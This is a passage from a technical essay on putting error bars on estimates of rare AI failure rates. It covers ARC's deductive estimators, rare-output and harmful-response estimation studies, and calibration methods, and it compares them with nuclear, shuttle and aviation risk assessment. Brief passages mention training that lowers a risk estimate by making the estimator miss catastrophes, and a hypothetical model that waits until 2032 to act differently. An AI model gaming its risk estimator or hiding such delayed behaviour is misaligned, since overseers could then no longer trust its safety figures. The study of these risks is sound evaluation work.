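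The selection is more direct if developers follow ARC's plan and train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. Training can then lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer or by making the estimator miss them.

Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks and would not work well throughout training. When they used its estimate of the loss to train a small network to imitate a random one, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training on random samples. One possible reason they give is the lack of guarantees for partly trained networks. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps, while a deductive estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

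They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require a record of the training. ARC has worked on the simple case of a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. Instead, ARC learns the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, then has to sum an infinite series built from them. When ARC described this work in 2025, it had no efficient general way to sum the series. In a later account of the programme, an ARC researcher writes that they don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of turning structure into better estimates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

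### Rare outputs of small language models

We have some measurements on trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one kind, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The quantity to estimate was the probability that the model's top prediction for the next token would be one particular token.

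For each of eight input distributions, they found the true probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. They compared:

- two kinds of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the target token. One changes the probabilities at each position separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter.
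- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which splits the model's final activations on random inputs into two uncorrelated parts, presumes that the parts are independent, and recombines them in every possible way. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones.
- a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.
- the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

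The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss. The last column shows the typical factor by which estimates were wrong, which we calculated from their second measure, the squared error of the logarithm.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
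| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, but it remained behind importance sampling. The remaining error therefore came from the presumption of independence. A standard error calculated from QLD's samples would have kept shrinking while this error stayed the same.

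These averages make poor error bars for a single target. For the random-walk method on the four-layer model, Markov's inequality gives a 95% range that extends by a factor of about 1,800 in either direction, while the targets spanned only a factor of 10,000. If the errors in the logarithm followed a bell curve, the factor would be 27 instead. We would need to know much more about the distribution of errors to choose between these figures.

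The results also depend on information that a tester wouldn't have. Several methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in QLD that had made it less accurate. Importance sampling now came last on average, because it often found no inputs that produced the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

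Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations, then repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the target token and spreads them out again under an assumed distribution. With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. QLD did best on all three when the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily. So even on the same small models, the best method depends on whether the tester has known answers to adjust with and which kind of error matters more.

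Parulekar and Liu's most useful result for error bars came from running QLD and the new method five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, and typically 0.2%. Nearly all of the error was the same in every run, so an error bar based on the spread between runs would have been at least nine times too narrow, and typically 22 times.

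The new method's accuracy also varied between kinds of input. When Parulekar and Liu assumed a bell curve for the activations, the method underestimated 92% of the targets by a factor of 1,000 or more on hexadecimal inputs. A distribution with much heavier tails reduced this to about 0%. The choice of distribution mattered far less on English words and Python code. A tester who checked the bell-curve version only on words and code could have concluded that it was safe to use. The comparison used 12 targets for each kind of input, but the difference is too large to be chance.

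### Calibration on reference cases

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an error bar without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose a tester runs the estimator on 19 reference cases with known answers and notes the largest error. A case could be a network, or a question about a network. The method assumes that the 19 cases and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank when we sort the 20 errors by size, so the probability that its error is larger than all the others is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore use the largest reference error as an error bar that covers the new case with at least 95% probability.

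With 99 reference cases, the tester can set the width of a 95% error bar from the fifth-largest error, so a single outlier no longer determines it. A 99.9% error bar requires at least 999 cases. For rare events, it makes sense to measure the error as a ratio, but then a reference estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. With only 19 cases, one such estimate would make the 95% error bar infinitely wide.

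The 95% is an average over possible sets of reference cases. An unusually easy set gives an error bar that is too narrow. With 19 reference cases, about one set in seven gives an error bar that covers less than 90% of new cases. A tester needs 59 reference cases to be 95% confident that the largest reference error covers at least 95% of new cases. The 3/n rule gives roughly the same number.

Random networks are exchangeable by construction. Networks trained with the same recipe and different random seeds are too, if the developer chooses which one to release without examining them. A developer who trains 20 models and releases the one with the lowest estimated failure rate breaks exchangeability, because that model's estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. Few developers could afford 19 spare training runs of their largest model. They would have to use smaller or older models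 as reference cases, and the estimator may be less accurate on the new model than on those. If one new model in ten has a structure that none of the reference models had, and the estimator always fails on such models, the share of misses rises from 5% to 14.5%.

Rare failures pose a further problem because testers know the true answers mainly for behaviours common enough to sample. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for this reason. But QLD's overestimates grew as tokens became rarer, so an error bar calibrated on common tokens could be too narrow for rare ones. Even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, which leaves the reference answer with a standard error of nearly 50%. For a failure rate of one in a trillion, sampling can't supply any reference answers.

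### Advice from the training run

ARC hopes to replace the average over random weights with an average over the networks that a training recipe produces. In this version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm tracks the training and produces an explanation for the estimator to use, in about the time that training takes. If such an algorithm existed, Markov's inequality would again give an error bar of 4.5 times the root-mean-square error, now for trained networks. That error bar would not apply to a seed or question that someone had picked for a reason.

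ARC's reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights until it finds one with an unusually high average output. The high average has no structural cause, but the explaining algorithm has access to the search, so its explanation can include the fact that the high average arose by chance. It has no short proof of this, so the estimator has to use the explanation without checking it.

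ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee would hold on average without any checking. Requiring explanations that the estimator can verify would multiply its allowed computing time by the length of the list of weights. A rough calculation explains this factor. If the weights take up b bits, there are 2^b possible networks. If their errors followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 1.2√b standard deviations, so its square would be about 1.4b times the typical squared error. Reducing it to the typical level by running the model on more inputs would take about b times as many runs. ARC doesn't expect that much computation to be feasible for a network with billions of weights.

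The guarantee therefore depends on the explanation coming from the agreed algorithm. An auditor who receives only the finished weights and an explanation can't confirm that it did. A developer could falsely claim that a model's failure rate happens to be far lower than its structure suggests, and the estimator would use the claim as if it were true.

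## Can a small random sample check a deductive estimate?

An auditor who can't verify an explanation of a model's weights can still run the model on random inputs. The simplest check is to calculate an ordinary confidence interval from these runs and see whether the deductive estimate falls inside it. However, this check doesn't narrow the interval, no matter how good the estimate is. The auditor can instead combine the deductive estimate with the random runs in a way that lets a good approximation narrow the interval without letting a bad one bias the result.

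### Sampling the difference

Let f(x) be the model's score on input x, and let g(x) be an approximation to it whose mean over the input distribution we know exactly. Since f(x) equals g(x) plus the difference f(x) − g(x),

mean of f = mean of g + mean of (f − g).

We already know the mean of g, so we only need to sample to estimate the mean of f − g. We run the model on n random inputs, average f(x) − g(x) over them, and add the mean of g. Statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is unbiased however poor g is, because the average of any function over random inputs is right on average. Its standard error is the standard deviation of f − g divided by √n.

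Suppose f has a standard deviation of 1 and f − g has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 runs, the standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05 for plain sampling and 0.2/√400 = 0.01 for the difference estimator. Plain sampling would need 10,000 runs to match that. If g had the same standard deviation as f but were uncorrelated with f, f − g would have a standard deviation of √2, so the error bar would be 41% wider than with plain sampling.

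We can try this with g(x) = x²/4 on the small network from earlier, whose output is |x| − 1 when |x| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The mean of x² is 1 for a standard normal input, so the mean of g is exactly 0.25, 50% above the true mean output of 0.167. The table compares this g with a constant, 0.153, the estimate we got by treating the last neuron's input as normal.

| Approximation g(x) | Mean of g | Standard deviation of f − g | Standard error with 400 runs |
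|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | – | 0.351 | 0.0175 |
| 0.153 for every x | 0.153 | 0.351 | 0.0175 |
| x²/4 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.0039 |

The constant is much closer to the true mean, but subtracting it from every score doesn't help because the spread stays the same. Subtracting x²/4 reduces the spread because x²/4 is high on the inputs where the output is high, even though it is a worse estimate of the mean. Plain sampling would need about 8,300 runs to be as precise.

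### Which deductive methods supply such a function?

Cumulant propagation gives only a mean, so it can't be used as g, but the Alignment Research Center's method for half-spaces can. It estimates the probability that a random vector x has a non-negative dot product with every one of k given vectors. The method starts with the constant function 1. For each vector in turn, it multiplies the current polynomial by a function that is 1 if x has a non-negative dot product with that vector and 0 if not. It then replaces the product with the polynomial of limited degree closest to it in squared error. The final estimate is the exact mean of the last polynomial.

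With two vectors at an angle of 60°, exactly a third of all directions meet both conditions. Let x have independent standard normal coordinates, and write z₁ and z₂ for its dot products with the two vectors, which we take to have length 1. If we allow only polynomials of degree 1, the best approximation to the first condition is 0.5 + 0.399z₁. Multiplying by the second condition and approximating again gives

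g(x) = 0.330 + 0.199(z₁ + z₂).

Both dot products have mean 0, so the deductive estimate is 0.330, close to the true 0.333. We can also evaluate g at any x, so we can sample the difference. With 400 runs, this gives a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.024 for plain sampling. A higher-degree g should reduce the standard error further.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses only the mean of the polynomial, and it would not count the combined method as mechanistic because that method relies on sampling. ARC's more general method for random products could also supply a g, but what it keeps depends on the effect on the final mean, so g may follow individual inputs less closely.

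The posterior mean from Bayesian quadrature can also serve as g. We can evaluate it on any input, and its average is the Bayesian estimate. Running the model on fresh random inputs then gives an error bar that doesn't depend on the prior.

The interval can still fail if f − g is almost always zero and occasionally huge, as when g(x) = x² and f has the narrow spike from earlier. A sample that misses the spike then gives an interval of zero width. A Hoeffding interval would again be very wide.

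### Predictions in place of an exact mean

For users' prompts, nobody has a useful g whose mean is known exactly. If g is easy to calculate, evaluators can instead estimate its mean from a large pool of responses. Usually f is a person's verdict on a response and g is an automatic grader's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, averages the grader's verdicts over N responses, then adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on n responses. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that this formula is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976.

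If the two sets of responses are independent, the estimate's variance is the variance of f − g divided by n, plus the variance of g divided by N. In our first example, suppose g has a standard deviation of 1 and we estimate its mean from 100,000 responses. The standard error is then √(0.04/400 + 1/100,000), or 0.0105, hardly more than the 0.01 when the mean was known.

A control variate is the same idea with an adjustable coefficient α, which multiplies g before we subtract it. The best α is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of g. With this α, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. A useless g gets a coefficient near zero, so it does little harm. Evaluators usually estimate α from the same labelled responses, which introduces a small bias.

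*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses control variates to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. This reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf grader, and by up to 24.8% with a grader trained further on human labels for other models. The reduction equals ρ², so the correlations were at most about 0.35 and 0.5. The 25-fold reduction in our example requires a correlation of about 0.98. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals from other models as control variates in tests of mathematical reasoning.

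A simpler method may get most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted responses into ten bins by the grader's score, had people label the same share of each bin, and combined the bins' averages. Also correcting for the scores within each bin reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

They also tried using early labels to decide where to collect later ones. This often reduced the error in one of their datasets, but ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An auditor who wants a valid interval should therefore fix the sampling plan in advance or use a method designed for adaptive choices. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents such a method for ranking models when earlier results determine which pair to compare next.

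Mozer warns about a bias that can arise when comparing two groups. Suppose an automatic grader overstates model A's failure rate by 2 percentage points and gets model B's right. If we pool the human labels and apply one correction to both models, the correction cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. Model A still looks 2 points worse compared with model B than it should, however many labels we collect. Correcting each model separately avoids this bias.

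### Random shifts of a regular design

Evenly spaced points often give a more accurate average than random ones, but they don't come with a sampling error bar. Randomised quasi-Monte Carlo provides one by shifting the whole set of points at random. For inputs between 0 and 1, we add the same random number to every point and subtract 1 from any point that passes 1. Each point is now equally likely to be anywhere, so the average is unbiased, and the points are still evenly spaced. We repeat this R times with new shifts and calculate a confidence interval from the R independent averages.

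For f(x) = x², ten evenly spaced points with a random shift have a standard error of 0.029, compared with 0.094 for ten random points. The table shows three ways to use 100 evaluations.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 random points | 0.030 |
| 10 shifts of 10 evenly spaced points | 0.009 |
| 1 shift of 100 evenly spaced points | 0.003 |

The last design is the most accurate, but we cannot estimate its error from a single shift. In *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, Owen (2025) describes this as a conflict between being accurate and knowing how accurate we are.

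The central limit theorem may not apply with few shifts, so L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues measured coverage directly in *Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators* (2023). They tested 2,400 combinations of six functions with known means, five ways of randomising the points, five sizes of point set, between 4 and 32 inputs, and 5, 10, 20 or 30 repetitions. For each combination, they calculated 1,000 nominal 95% intervals and counted the method as failing if fewer than 92.7% contained the true mean.

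The ordinary interval based on Student's t-distribution failed in 3 combinations. Two bootstrap methods, which estimate the spread by resampling the R averages, failed in 81 and 1,698 combinations. The 15 lowest coverages for the ordinary interval all occurred with five repetitions, and Owen recommends at least ten.

The ordinary interval did well even when the averages were far from a bell curve, because their distribution was usually close to symmetric. Rare failures could make it lopsided, because most shifts would yield no failures and a few would yield several. L'Ecuyer and colleagues deliberately left rare events out of their tests.

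*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) studies intervals that are valid for any number of repetitions when scores have known limits. According to Owen, they narrow faster than intervals from plain sampling, but more slowly than the actual error. All of these methods need inputs with numerical coordinates, so they are better suited to a network that steers an aircraft than to one that answers prompts.

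### Importance sampling

For rare events, it often makes more sense to change which outputs we draw. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a given request. This probability can be small without being zero. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 responses drawn per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

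To avoid drawing so many, they sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations. If p(y) is the original model's probability of response y and q(y) is the unsafe version's, the estimate is the average of p(y)/q(y) over all the responses drawn, counting harmless ones as 0. Both probabilities are easy to calculate from the models. The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

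This is harder for inputs. Parulekar and Liu note that it requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for users' prompts.

The estimate is unbiased only if q(y) is positive for every harmful response the original model can give. Suppose the original model fails in way A with probability 1 in 10,000 and in way B with probability 1 in 1,000. The unsafe version fails in way A half the time but never in way B, and each A failure has a weight of 0.0002. Out of 500 responses, about 250 are A failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The 95% interval is narrow, from 0.000091 to 0.000109, but the true rate is 0.0011, 11 times the estimate.

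Angell and colleagues guard against this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's at each token, so that no possible response has zero probability. That makes the estimate right on average, but the interval can still be wrong. Suppose we draw one response in ten from the original model in our example. Only about 50 of the 500 responses then have any chance of showing B, and there is a 95% chance that none does. If none does, the estimate is still close to 0.0001, with a narrow interval. The other 5% of the time, the estimate is about 0.02. So about 95% of these intervals miss the true rate.

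In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second distribution. They regularly shift computation towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, so the method still depends on recognising early signs of a failure.

### Refuting a low rate and confirming one

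Suppose a developer uses a deductive estimate to claim that a model's failure rate is 1 in a million. To confirm this by plain sampling, an auditor needs about 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Showing that the claim is badly wrong can take far fewer runs. The table shows what 3,000 runs could reveal.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|
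| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% |

A single failure would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would have only a 0.3% chance of occurring if the claim were true. A sample with no failures is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and that a flaw would mean a true rate of 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.6%. The average risk falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 6.5 in a million, which is still more than six times the developer's figure. If a flaw would instead mean a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same runs lower the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 9.8%.

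The difference estimator has the same limit. Suppose f and g are both 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and they agree on all n random inputs. Then, with 95% confidence, they disagree on less than 3/n of all inputs, so the true rate is within 3/n of the mean of g. A margin of 1 in a million again requires about 3 million runs.

### From common events to rare ones

An auditor can also test a deductive method on more common events in the same model and see how its errors change as the events become rarer. In the small network, we used a normal approximation to estimate how often the last neuron's input exceeds 3. The table shows how many cases we should expect in 1,000 random runs at this threshold and lower ones.

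| Threshold | True expected number | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317 | 369 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.00005 |

A sample of 1,000 would very probably show that the approximation is slightly too high at 0 and about half the true value at 1. It would usually contain a few cases above 2, where the approximation leads us to expect none. This pattern would give an auditor good reason to distrust the approximation's figure for 3, even though the sample would almost certainly contain no case above 3.

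We can also extrapolate from the sample itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with elicitation probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's response to it shows some behaviour. It can be measured even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few responses. The researchers wrote queries designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

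The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top query in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight in the scores, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the top query in 100,000.

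In the main test, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

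These forecasts don't come with error bars, and Jones and colleagues list adding them as future work. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different set of queries can change the forecast a lot. The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and kept the type of query the same. Keeping the type the same matters because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

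Extrapolation also requires the common cases to be informative about the rare ones, and they may not be for Hilton's model, which waits until 2032 to act differently.

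## How do other fields treat risk figures that do not rest on samples?

Laboratories, nuclear regulators, aircraft makers, banks and governments have for decades used figures that random sampling alone could not give them. There is therefore a record of what they require besides the figure and of how often their error bars were too narrow.

### Judged uncertainties in measurement

A laboratory that weighs an object ten times can calculate a standard error from the spread of the readings. But the spread doesn't reveal whether the scale is off, because that would shift all ten readings equally. Under JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to stating uncertainty in measurement, laboratories assess both kinds of error. A Type A uncertainty comes from the statistics of repeated observations. A Type B uncertainty comes from any other information, such as a calibration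 certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments.

The laboratory expresses each Type B uncertainty as a standard deviation. If it knows only that an error lies between −a and a, it treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of a/√3. When the errors are unrelated, their variances add, whether they are Type A or Type B. A range of two combined standard deviations on either side of the estimate has roughly 95% coverage.

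We can do the same for the coding assistant's deletion rate of 5%, which had a standard error of 0.69 percentage points after 1,000 runs. Suppose the people who checked the automatic grader judge that its mistakes could shift the measured rate by up to 1 point in either direction. That gives a Type B uncertainty of 1/√3, or 0.58 points. The combined uncertainty is √(0.69² + 0.58²) = 0.90 points, so the range is 5% ± 1.8 points. The table shows what happens with more runs.

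| Runs | Type A (sampling) | Type B (grader) | Combined | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.90 | ±1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.62 | ±1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.58 | ±1.2 |

After 10,000 runs, the tester would gain more from studying the grader than from running the assistant again.

The 95% now depends partly on somebody's belief. JCGM defends this on the grounds that statistics from a few readings are unreliable too. With ten readings, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 24%, so an informed judgement can be just as good. However, the laboratory has to list every component of the uncertainty and explain where it came from, so that others can change an item they disagree with and recalculate.

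A deductive estimate of a mean output could enter such a list as one more Type B component, but rare catastrophes fit the scheme badly. One example is the model that has a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ with 99.9% probability and 10⁻⁶ otherwise, because the three conditions for failure may not be independent. The standard deviation is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the usual range of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from a negative number to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and leaves out the 10⁻⁶ that a regulator would worry about. A scale's certificate also rests on comparisons with reference weights, and nobody has a reference for the relations that a heuristic argument overlooks.

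Even in physics, uncertainties estimated by judgement have tended to be too small. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, a difference of four times the stated error.

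In *Not Normal*, David Bailey (2017) studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, mostly from medicine and physics. Measurements of the same quantity disagreed by five standard deviations up to 100,000 times as often as a bell curve would imply. Multiplying every error bar by two or three would therefore make the ranges too wide in ordinary cases and still too narrow in the worst ones.

### Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

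In the early 1970s, US officials wanted to know how likely a reactor core was to melt, but they had no core melts in commercial reactors to count. They recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to calculate the probability. He proposed using fault trees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A fault tree traces an accident back through AND and OR gates to the failures of single parts, and is much like the logic circuits that Christiano and colleagues analysed. The Reactor Safety Study (1975) put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five.

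The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked seven outside experts to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended wider use. The reviewers could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. The data were often sparse, and the study dealt poorly with failures with a common cause. It had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the error bounds.

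Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticised the study's estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures also caused the other two rods to fail, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The study treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to prefer either. They also considered the lower bound absurd. The estimate therefore depended mainly on how the analysts averaged two guesses about dependence, and hardly at all on data.

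In their review, Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement in principle. They noted that betting odds in horse races, which are also opinions, match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors see thousands of races, and nobody had comparable experience with bursting reactor vessels. Where data are scarce and theories disagree, the reviewers preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

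WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as saying it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Soon afterwards, in March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its overall figure was not, because it had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings.

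Industry analysts accepted less of the criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a report by their research institute that found the error bounds "perhaps understated", but not necessarily by much. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimates that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. An estimate can therefore be both too pessimistic and too confident, so a developer's assurance that a figure is "conservative" can't replace an error bar.

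The NRC's current guidance, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, separates three kinds of doubt about such calculations:

- Parameter uncertainty means that analysts don't know the exact failure rates. They give each rate a probability distribution and carry these distributions through the fault tree.
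- Model uncertainty means that experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling. Analysts repeat the calculation with other credible assumptions and check whether the decision would change.
- Completeness uncertainty means that the calculation leaves something out. If analysts know what is missing, they can calculate an upper limit for its contribution. For omissions that nobody has thought of, the NRC relies on safety margins.

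When analysts carry the distributions through a risk model, they can underestimate the risk if they ignore that parts of the same type share an uncertain failure probability. Suppose a pipe leaks only if two valves of the same type both fail, and the failure probability for this type is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. The average is 0.001, and squaring it gives 1 in a million. But whichever probability is right applies to both valves, so we have to average the two squares, which gives 1.81 in a million. With three valves, the correct figure is 3.4 times the cube of the average. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to include the correlation between such parts' failure probabilities wherever it matters. In many applications, the NRC then compares the mean of the resulting distribution with a fixed limit. The industry's standard also requires peer review of the risk model.

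The three kinds of doubt apply to deductive estimates too. An analyst of a neural network may be unsure of the input distribution's parameters, of which cumulants to track, and of whether some unknown structure matters. The first doubt is the easiest to express in numbers, so the risk is that a report will give an error bar for that one alone. The rest of the nuclear approach is harder to copy, because neurons have no separate failure records like those that many plants keep for valves and pumps, and their connections come from training rather than from an engineer's design.

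NASA's risk figures for the Space Shuttle rested much less on experience. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and thought special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100.

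The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost. The chance of losing at least two is 39% if the risk of loss per flight is 1 in 100, but about 1 in a million if it is 1 in 100,000. The crude count of failures among other rockets was a far better guide than the managers' reasons for thinking the shuttle was different. AI developers also have reasons to think their newest model is unlike earlier ones, and sometimes they will be right, but an auditor can ask how often such claims have held up before.

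### Aircraft

Aviation regulators require each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to have an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the number as a goal of at most one accident in 10 million hours, divided among 100 assumed types of failure. By the 3/n rule, confirming that one type meets the limit would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night.

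Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for hardware by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that this doesn't work for software. Suppose three teams each write a flight program, the aircraft follows the majority, and each program is wrong on one run in a million. If the errors are independent, two programs are wrong together on about 3 runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100 per hour.

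Testing the combined system can't settle whether the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the programs should fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing no shared failures. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never prove it for extremely reliable ones.

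John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published a paper on the problem in 1993. The 10⁻⁹ requirement had prompted it, they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their argument is Bayesian. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run perfectly for a year therefore has an even chance of surviving a second year. After 100 perfect years, its chance of surviving a billion more hours is still below 0.1%. Anyone who believes after a feasible test that a program meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement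 must have been nearly convinced before the test began, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no evidence strong enough to justify that prior confidence.

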